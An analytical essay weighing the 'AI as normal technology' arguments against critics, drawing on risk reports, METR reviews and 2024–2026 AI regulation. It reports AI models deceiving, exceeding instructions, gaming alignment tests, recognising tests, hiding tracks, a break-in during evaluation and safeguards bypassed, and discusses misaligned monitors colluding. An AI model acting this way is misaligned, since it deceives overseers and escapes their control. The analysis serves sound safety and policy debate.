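For their second ground, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason for keeping to older methods is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

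They think the same caution protects people from AI that pursues the wrong goal. A system has to do well at less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips quickly ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

The most detailed reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from 2025. The group had earlier published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build systems far beyond human ability. The reply argues that the most eager users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, most of them without waiting for a hospital to test it, and another in which AI use among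 legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

These figures measure how many people use AI, though, not how many decisions they have handed over to it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for mistakes still chooses the treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

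A stronger objection, from the AI Futures Project, is that the most important users are the AI companies themselves. A company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is ready, without persuading a hospital board or a regulator. If this speeds up research enough, very capable systems could exist before the rest of the economy has adjusted to earlier ones. The group also expects governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis.

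The Hugging Face break-in supports this objection. It happened during an evaluation, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented it. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models.

The incident also shows where the reference class stops being useful. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the inference from "AI's effects arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies". Electricity's history is good evidence about how long factories take to reorganise, but very weak evidence about what a capable AI system might do inside the company that built it.

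### Whether ordinary controls will hold

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They think the way to stay safe is to stop those capabilities from turning into power. A company can audit a system before using it and then monitor what it does. It can limit the system to the data and tools its task requires, and install a circuit breaker that stops the system when it crosses a set threshold. It can also use a simpler, more reliable AI system to watch a more capable one. Engineers already use versions of most of these methods, so there is a lot of experience to learn from.

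Nearly all of that experience comes from machines that weren't working against their controls, or from human attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor think the lessons will carry over because they predict that AI systems nobody has built yet won't be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them.

The AI Futures Project agrees that controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail beyond it. Ordinary computer security assumes that defenders know which of their own tools they can trust, and that attackers won't spend a government's resources on one target. An intelligence agency can't assume either. However good its computer security is, it also has to worry that some of its staff are spies. The group thinks very capable AI would put everybody in that position. If the AI systems on guard were misaligned too, they might make a deal with the systems they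 were supposed to stop.

This comparison works only if AI becomes that capable and has its own aims, so the dispute about controls is mostly about future capabilities. Neither side has a tested theory of how controls perform against an AI that can outwit their designers.

Kapoor and Narayanan's position has become more conditional since 2025. In their 2026 essay, they call controlling AI agents an unsolved problem and are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capabilities, given the right investment and policies. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves. This amounts to saying that people can keep AI safe if they work at it, not that it will be safe by default.

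They do find something encouraging in the 2026 incidents. The misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, which fits the view that danger will grow gradually and give some warning. This is reasonable evidence that *some* warnings arrive early. But an agent that hid its tracks well wouldn't appear among the known incidents, so those would tend to involve clumsy agents whether or not others had gone undetected.

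### Whether current models are well behaved

The fourth ground has the most direct support, because anyone can use a current model and see that it mostly does what people ask. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a more careful version of this claim, about only the company's own recent models. Anthropic concludes that it is "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment that runs throughout a model's behaviour. It has four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the way it trained these particular models, and an assessment of their behaviour. It thinks each kind alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

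Adding up weaker evidence like this is sound if the checks would fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four checks had a 50% chance of missing a badly misaligned model. All four would miss it about 6% of the time if they were independent, but 50% of the time if they shared one blind spot. A model that can recognize tests could create such a blind spot. Anthropic lists that possibility among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models get larger.

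Earlier models from the same company are a far closer reference class than animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. But they were less capable than the models people now want to predict, and the company's assurances have weakened slightly as capabilities have grown. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible", and in 2026 Anthropic called the risk from its newer models low.

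METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed both assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also found the risk low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. A year later, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was still the models' limited capabilities, not the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

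This review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The review supports a low estimate for the models of July 2026, but it gives little support to the fourth ground. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reason weakens as models become more capable.

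OpenAI had a problem with the fourth ground in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within authorised limits and reporting what it had done.

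OpenAI, a leading company, used the best methods it had and got a model that was in some ways worse behaved than the one before. That counts against the fourth ground. It somewhat supports the first, because OpenAI ran the tests and gave up a launch when the model failed them. However, an unreleased model can still do damage, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and catching one bad model doesn't show how many others the same tests would miss.

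Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has an established way to measure whether more capable AI would try to weaken human control or take over. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game those tests. If she is right, claims that a future model will be safe have the same weakness as a p(doom), because nobody can show which assessors are good at judging this risk.

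The following table applies the four tests to each ground, taken as a forecast that AI won't cause a catastrophe.

| Ground | Reference class | Tested theory | Agreement | Checkable skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pays | Good for ordinary accidents only | Yes, but it predicts too little care | Good for ordinary accidents only | Some, including a failed prediction about basic precautions |
| Adoption is slow | Good for customers, poor for AI companies | Partly | Poor | Good for adoption, poor for its effect on safety |
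| Ordinary controls suffice | Good up to roughly human ability | Not beyond that | Poor beyond that | Current systems only |
| Models behave well | Earlier, less capable models | No | Poor | No settled measure |

All four are much better as forecasts of ordinary accidents with current AI. Someone who opposes a strict rule for customer service chatbots could cite the first two with some confidence. But opposing a halt on the grounds that very capable AI won't escape control means extrapolating well beyond the evidence, much as people do when they estimate the chance of extinction.

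### What a median leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor devote only a couple of sentences to how confident they are in their predictions. They write that they can't be certain but aim to describe what they "view as the median outcome", and that they have not tried to quantify probabilities.

A median splits a range of outcomes in half. If someone lined up every possible future from the least harmful to the most harmful, there would be a 50% chance of something no worse than the median and a 50% chance of something at least as bad. So calling an outcome the median is already a claim about probability. But it is a claim about the middle of the range, and catastrophe is at the far end. Here are two people who agree about the median:

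| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI does no more harm than past technologies | 60% | 60% |
| AI does worse harm, but humanity recovers | 39.9% | 25% |
| AI kills everyone | 0.1% | 15% |

Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 15% could both sincerely write that AI will probably be a normal technology. With about eight billion people alive, the first probability implies about 8 million expected deaths from extinction and the second implies 1.2 billion. Similarly, a house probably won't burn down next year, whether or not its wiring is faulty.

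Perhaps Narayanan and Kapoor meant only the most likely outcome. That would be an even weaker claim, since the most likely of many outcomes can have a probability well below 50%. The AI Futures Project writes that it couldn't get them to commit to a probability of transformative AI by any particular date.

They don't need one for policies that would help however AI turns out, which get most of their attention. But they also recommend, cautiously and for now, some policies that they say might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, such as promoting open models. Whether that is wise depends on how likely such an AI is and how bad losing control of it would be. The median contains neither, so here they rely on an unstated judgement that the danger is small enough to accept. That judgement would do no better on the four tests than the estimates they reject. They partly allow for this by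 adding that governments should be ready to change course.

### Calling a risk speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most "speculative" of the risks they discuss. They mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that more observation or research could settle it. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with forecasting nuclear war, where they think the uncertainty is mostly about future events that more observation won't reveal.

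The AI Futures Project replies that this is only a difference of degree. Present facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, also affect the chance of nuclear war. Forecasters disagree about that risk too. On Metaculus, the lower quartile for a nuclear war before 2050 was 16% and the upper was 40%.

Even if the distinction holds, it doesn't make a risk small. If someone sees a 10% chance that the danger from misalignment is real, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if it is, their overall estimate is 3%, which is higher than the 2% that astronomers gave for YR4. The distinction is more relevant to timing, because waiting for evidence makes sense if the evidence will come before the harm. Astronomers had seven years to measure its orbit, but nobody knows whether AI researchers will have an answer in time.

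The AI Futures Project uses the early dismissal of COVID as its main example, as Alexander does in his reply to Cowen. One case can't show how often speculative dangers turn out to be real, and the group mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as one that may have come to nothing. It also reads Narayanan and Kapoor as telling policymakers not to focus on speculative risks. That goes further than their text, and the group acknowledges that they don't explicitly recommend this.

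Its complaint about consistency is better. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the erosion of social trust by AI as a serious concern, though nobody has a precise model of that either. Their answer is that earlier technologies caused plenty of social disruption, especially during the Industrial Revolution. Supporting a free press also restricts nobody. Those are real reasons to treat the two risks differently, though the precedents are for disruption in general and provide little evidence about trust in particular.

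### What the two camps agreed on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk with three AI 2027 authors. All five said that alignment was unsolved. They expected AI systems to remain misaligned, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations", and thought people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They also agreed that current AI should not autonomously control critical systems, such as data centres and nuclear weapons, and that outside auditors should regularly check the most advanced models. So the best-known defenders of the first three grounds reject the fourth, and their safeguards have to work on models that may be misaligned.

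The two camps also agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They doubt this will happen because they think strong AGI can only come from long interaction with the real world, which limits the pace. The AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, later than the 2028, 2031 and 2031 they had given seven months earlier.

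The case for safety by default therefore depends heavily on a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and people who expected slow improvement have a poor record. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, and Kapoor and Narayanan now say they did too, in areas such as cybersecurity.

One of their 2025 predictions may also turn out to be wrong. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The AI Futures Project replied that there was no reason to think the limit was at the human level. AI forecasters have since at least matched top humans on ordinary questions. A tie is consistent with the prediction, but a clear AI lead would refute it. A further test comes from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal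 technology a misnomer*, which reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

Forecasts of slow economic *effects* have held up better, as the gap between code and released software suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor had never argued that AI would keep doing badly on tests. In the joint statement, they thought AI might outscore the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but they expected people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

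In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues still expected AI's effects to be slow, even though AI was improving fast. They described institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform, and alignment as one defence among several. They had started a research organisation, partly to look for early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. In the organisation's first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at open-ended ones, and that the gap is growing.

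METR found more cause for concern after seeing extensive private data from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This matters especially for the normal technology view, because Narayanan and Kapoor concede, in a passage that Asterisk reprints, that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their concession is more useful to a policymaker than the median because it identifies an observable development that would count against their forecast.

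## Put claims about speeding up and slowing down to the same tests

Near the end of their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", a claim they promise to argue for in a later essay. The claim was criticized as selective because it is itself a forecast about extinction. It compares the chance of catastrophe with and without restrictions, though the rest of the essay argues that nobody can estimate such chances.

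Aryeh Englander made this objection in a comment below the essay. He was willing to accept that extinction forecasts are unreliable, but he asked how anyone could then be confident that restrictions make extinction more likely. He didn't conclude that governments should restrict AI, because that seemed no clearer to him. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is to choose policies that would help on balance even if the risk is negligible, and he suggested that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

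Narayanan and Kapoor could defend themselves by arguing that people can sometimes know the direction of a change without knowing the level. We can know that removing the smoke alarms from a house makes a death more likely without knowing the probability of a fire there. If restrictions are like that, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that restrictions raise the risk and still refuse to put a number on it. Whether this defence works depends on how restrictions are supposed to raise the risk, which they explained in 2025 and 2026.

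### The argument in 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay argues against nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI models, for example through licences to build them, bans on open models (which anyone can download) and export controls on chips. They expect nonproliferation to leave a few companies supplying everyone, so that a flaw in one model becomes a flaw in every product built on it. They compare this to the worms that spread in the 2000s through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. They also argue that a society that relied on keeping models out of the wrong hands would be badly prepared if somebody leaked or stole one. They prefer resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

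But they argue that drastic measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, while nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence. Open models, by contrast, help society adapt to normal AI but could let a superintelligence escape control. So unlike removing smoke alarms, which only makes a building less safe, restrictions could help or harm overall, depending on which kind of AI is coming.

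Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose restrictions lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if superintelligence is coming and raise it by 0.5 points if it isn't. If q is the chance that it is coming, the expected change in percentage points is

0.5(1 − q) − 2q.

This is zero when q is 20%, so restrictions raise the overall risk when q is lower than that and reduce it when q is higher. Other numbers would move the threshold, but there will always be a threshold if the two effects have opposite signs. Anyone who says that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk is therefore relying on estimates of how likely superintelligence is and how much restrictions would help if it came.

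There is another gap between the 2025 argument and the 2024 sentence. The harms Narayanan and Kapoor most expect from normal AI include inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power, which they call extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential". Restrictions could make all of these harms worse without making extinction more likely.

The essay does describe one direct route to greater existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers who don't trust users will hand safety decisions to the AI system. To judge whether a request is malicious, the system might need access to the user's search history and other private data. Developers might also build large organisations of AI agents under their own control instead of adding agents to existing organisations. Each of these choices gives AI systems more autonomy or access, which is how a superintelligence could gain power.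 This is a reasonable worry about some safety measures, but it relies on an untested theory about how companies would respond to restrictions. A licensing authority could also forbid such designs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about the effects of nonproliferation varies within the essay. In one passage they write that the consequences of policies, including doing nothing, are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction", and that nonproliferation *might* make catastrophic risks worse. That is consistent with their view of forecasting. Later they write that, with limited exceptions, nonproliferation measures worsen AI risks in the long run. This stronger claim needs much more support.

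Narayanan and Kapoor also come close to accepting Englander's suggestion. They recommend policies that would be helpful, or at least harmless, even if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. By their own account, nonproliferation fails this test because it would do harm if AI is normal, and promoting open models fails it because it would do harm if AI is not.

### The 2026 exchange with Thompson

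In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (May 2026) praised the normal technology view and agreed that it fitted the economic evidence so far. He was much less convinced by it on safety, pointing to risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to abilities that surprise even the models' developers. Kapoor and Narayanan read him as supporting "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release, though they found him vague about which limits.

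Their reply has three main claims. Nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. It would gain only a few months, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. And it would lead to ever stricter controls as governments tried to make it work. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. Even with that physical bottleneck, limiting their spread has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force.

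The lag of open models is the best-supported part of this argument, because anyone can compare the models and their release dates. It is good evidence that keeping one company's model off the market won't keep similar abilities away from attackers for long, but weaker evidence about strict nonproliferation. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves attribute the short lag partly to the leading companies selling access to their models so widely. Strict controls would restrict that access, so the lag might grow, though nobody knows by how much.

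A delay of a few months may also be worth having. If a company can give software makers three months to fix their products before a model that finds security flaws becomes widely available, many of the flaws will be gone by the time attackers can use the model to look for them. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They write that voluntary testing before release could help defenders prepare, but they object to relying on the delay and failing to use it.

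The forecast of ever stricter controls has weaker support. Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is encryption. The US government put export controls on encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions later reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

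This is good evidence that governments can misjudge a digital technology and that restricting one can put large benefits at risk. But the controls on encryption ended, so they are an odd precedent for controls that keep growing. In another of their examples, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed in 1995 to ban bomb-making instructions from the internet, and Congress eventually passed a much narrower law. Only their example of dynamite, which led to terrorist attacks and then to more surveillance by the FBI, ended in a lasting expansion of government power. Three cases with different outcomes are too few to estimate how often such an expansion happens.

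Whether nonproliferation is brittle depends on how likely a breakthrough in cheap training is and how unprepared society would be for it, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate neither. Their alternative, resilience, also depends on a forecast, because it works only if governments invest in it. They describe the American government's record on this as underwhelming.

The reply is mostly about people misusing AI, not about AI escaping control. It makes a fairly good case that limiting access has substantial drawbacks and that people can get around the limits. It doesn't show that limiting access makes *extinction* more likely, so the sentence from 2024 remains an unquantified forecast.

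Thompson's arguments have similar weaknesses. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI improving itself without human help by 2028 at 60%. Thompson compares this to the odds that prediction markets give the Democrats in the next presidential election. The numbers are the same, but people can check prediction markets against many past elections, and nobody has a record of forecasting self-improving AI.

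### Whether faster development does no harm

Few people say outright that speeding up AI is harmless. Andreessen comes close when he writes that any slowdown will lead to deaths, and Cowen's advice to take the plunge depends on at least the weaker claim that going faster does more good than harm. The usual arguments for these claims are that the benefits will arrive sooner, better AI will improve defences, and rivals wouldn't stop anyway.

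If AI's benefits are real, delaying them harms some people, such as those who die a year before a treatment arrives. But estimates of that harm depend on forecasts of the benefits, and the largest forecasts do as badly on the four tests as the extinction estimates. A delay would also postpone most of the benefits, whereas a catastrophe could permanently destroy them.

There is better evidence that AI helps defenders. Automated tools have long been far better than people at finding certain software flaws, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that anyone could download them. Defenders still benefited more, partly because they know their own systems better than an attacker does. Google has since added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. These tools are a useful reference class, though Kapoor and Narayanan note that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early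 years of the internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites.

However, defenders gain from faster development only if they use the new tools before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of slow adoption suggests that many won't. Kapoor and Narayanan list hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies among the systems most in danger, and they don't expect the transition to be smooth by default. If models improve faster but hospitals adopt new tools no faster than they do now, the gap between attackers and hospitals will probably widen.

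The argument about rivals is a forecast of what other companies and countries would do. It has some support, because developers have often caught up with each other within months. But if rivals catch up so quickly that a restriction gains only a few months, racing ahead also gains a lead of only a few months. An opponent of restriction who considers those months worthless to a regulator but decisive for an American company has to explain the difference. Even if slowing one company wouldn't help, slowing everyone might still make the field safer.

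Recent evidence makes it harder to assume that speed is harmless. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate as a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

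Faster progress shortens the time people have to prepare, though it is not itself a harm. Suppose a hospital group needs 18 months to replace its old software. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, models would improve in those 18 months as much as they used to in about 34 months. Someone who says society will adapt in time has to show that it can adapt faster too.

Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at less than a factor of two in August, but said in a private version that it was plausible the company had exceeded that. Forecasts of AI's pace are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, but only if companies release the data.

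A rise in AI-assisted attacks would be more direct evidence that fast development does harm, but it would not show whether slower development would have prevented the attacks or only delayed them.

People who want a slowdown also rely on a forecast that the extra time would make AI safer. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Slowing down would help if researchers used the time to improve safety and less careful developers didn't take the lead. It would help much less if, as Cowen suggests, researchers can learn to control powerful models only by studying them. No past case is a good guide, because no government has slowed a technology that was helping to develop itself. So the forecast that a slowdown would reduce the risk is about as hard to support as the forecast that restrictions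 would increase it.

### California's vetoed bill

The 2024 dispute over California's Senate Bill 1047 shows how people apply these standards to a real bill. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down every copy they controlled. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

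Many opponents called these harms hypothetical and said lawmakers should wait for evidence. In his veto message, Newsom also asked for rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. At the same time, opponents predicted the bill would hurt start-ups and stop companies from publishing open models.

The prediction about start-ups was weak in its simplest form, because a company that has raised $20 million can't spend $100 million on training a model. The indirect version was stronger. Many start-ups build on open models from large companies, and a large company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the law could hold the company responsible for what others did with the model, the company might stop releasing open models. This is plausible, but we can't tell from it how many companies would have stopped or how many start-ups would have suffered.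 Opponents could have tried to estimate the size of the effect from similar cases, such as investment in European technology companies before and after the EU's 2018 privacy law.

Supporters, who included Geoffrey Hinton, also had to forecast that critical harms were likely enough to justify a law, that the bill would make them less likely, and that it would impose little burden. To support the last forecast, they could point to the high threshold and to the leading companies' existing promises to test their models. Anthropic was more careful, writing that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but that it wasn't certain of this.

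| Claim in 2024 | Main support at the time | How one could check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI could soon cause critical harm | Expert judgement and early tests of models | Partly, by testing models for dangerous abilities |
| The bill would make that harm less likely | Experience with safety plans in other industries | With difficulty, because the harm is rare |
| The bill would hurt start-ups | Judgement about indirect effects | By counting start-ups and investment after a few years |
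| The bill would discourage open models | A plausible effect of legal liability | By counting releases after a few years |
| The bill would cost developers little | The threshold and the companies' own promises | By measuring costs after a few years |

The economic predictions in the table are much easier to check than the safety ones. An opponent could reasonably give them some extra weight for that reason, but they are still only forecasts. Opponents who demanded observed evidence of catastrophe but relied on an unmeasured loss of start-ups applied a double standard. So did supporters who trusted AI experts about the danger but dismissed the industry's warnings about cost as self-interest, because both the experts and the industry knew something about the subject and had a stake in the answer.

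Some opposition didn't depend on economic damage. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many scholars opposed the bill mainly because they thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing their work for the online journal Jotwell, emphasises a different reason. He reads them as opposing only aggressive laws like the vetoed bill, because rules written this early would address the wrong problems. They compare this to trying to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Their objection is also a forecast, and it is stronger against detailed technical rules than against a duty to report accidents, which remains useful when the accidents are unexpected.

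Two years later, some of the supporters' concerns look less hypothetical. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) notes that AI models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. This supports the worry about cyberattacks but doesn't show that mass casualties were likely or that the bill would have prevented the incidents.

### What the later rules have shown

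After the veto, California tried a lighter approach. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that Senate Bill 53 would become a transparency law for the largest AI companies, following advice from experts Newsom had convened. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill and that it lost safety and liability provisions before it passed. The law mainly requires companies to disclose how they manage risks and to report serious incidents, so it is more a disclosure requirement than a restriction.

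Ziosi describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early could lock in bad policies, and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm, so the state requires companies to produce evidence that later laws can use. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar ones passed in New York and Illinois.

In the year after the law passed, AI made what Ziosi calls striking advances, and the acceleration that METR measured was at a company based in San Francisco. So the law clearly didn't halt the leading developers. This is little evidence of how Senate Bill 1047 would have affected them, since that bill would have required much more. We also can't tell how fast progress would have been without the new law, or whether the law has made AI safer. California was still working out which companies the law should cover,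 how detailed their safety plans should be and how to sort through incident reports.

The federal government went much further on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models for everyone. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic traced the government's concern to Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. By 1 July the government had lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations the government had approved.

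People drew different lessons from this. *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (R Street Institute, 2026) quoted two opponents of AI regulation, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who saw an "escalation of government intervention". *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) presented the episode as further evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation. By the end of June, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported mounting criticism.

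The effects of the withdrawal are mostly unknown, so they support neither lesson. Customers lost access to two new models for nineteen days, which must have harmed some of them. Attackers may have lost access too, but nobody can say whether any would have used the bypass in that time, or whether they switched to other models. That period is also far too short to learn anything about existential risk.

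The events of June are more informative about Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast that controls would grow. They wrote their reply to Thompson when the president's executive order on AI was still a rumour. The order he signed in June described a voluntary review of advanced models for up to 30 days before release. That month the government also forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. By October Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and the government had still not published its rules.

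This is a success for their forecast, which they made early enough for the result to count as evidence. But it doesn't confirm the whole mechanism they described. They expected demands for control to grow because supporters of nonproliferation wouldn't say where to stop. The administration that imposed these controls acted after a specific security report, and its officials had spent much of the previous year and a half warning against excessive caution. It also lifted most of the restrictions on Fable 5 within three weeks. So far the controls have grown in some ways and shrunk in others, much as they did with encryption.

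## Ask whether one side should carry more of the burden of proof

Holding one side to a stricter standard can be fair. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor carries the burden of proof, and most people think there are good reasons for this. A double standard about AI is selective only if nothing justifies it. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore admit that nobody can forecast the effects of restrictions very well and still maintain that people who want restrictions should carry more of the burden of proof.

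### Legitimacy and the footnote on burden

In their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a policymaker who acts on a forecast owes the public an explanation, and has to get it from the forecaster. By contrast, someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because anyone can ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor say a core principle of liberal democracy is that the state shouldn't limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They give the example of restricting the release of open models, which would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from those models. The government would have to persuade them to make this sacrifice because of a speculative future risk.

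Narayanan and Kapoor seem to intend this principle to apply less strictly when the stakes are lower. They write that explanation matters especially when a policy is costly and its costs fall unevenly. For lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, they think it less critical that a forecast satisfy every reasonable person. On this reading, a reporting duty needs some justification, but far less than a halt does. A strict version would rule out too much, because reasonable people reject the forecasts behind plenty of ordinary laws, such as those on minimum wages or bank reserves, and governments still have to decide.

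It also matters which belief a policy relies on. Reasonable people can reject the claim that the chance of extinction is 3%, but it is harder to deny that nobody knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves agreed with AI 2027 that alignment is unsolved. A government could rely on that shared belief to require safety tests, but the belief isn't enough to justify a halt. Nobody can prove that aliens won't invade either, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about that. A government needs some positive reason to take a danger seriously, and a stronger reason for a more burdensome policy.

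In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor call the burden of evidence "asymmetric". They argue that people who cite high estimates of existential risk to justify policies that restrict freedom must defend those estimates, including against the suspicion that they are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor would examine low estimates just as closely if, "in some strange future world", people used them to justify restrictive policies. For now, they treat the question of whether estimates are too low as outside their discussion.

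The footnote confuses who has to provide evidence with which evidence counts. A prosecutor carries the burden of proof, but the jury still listens to both sides. If it heard only reasons for doubt, it would acquit nearly everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly ask supporters of restriction to justify a 3% estimate, but anyone who wants to know whether 3% is too high has to consider biases in both directions.

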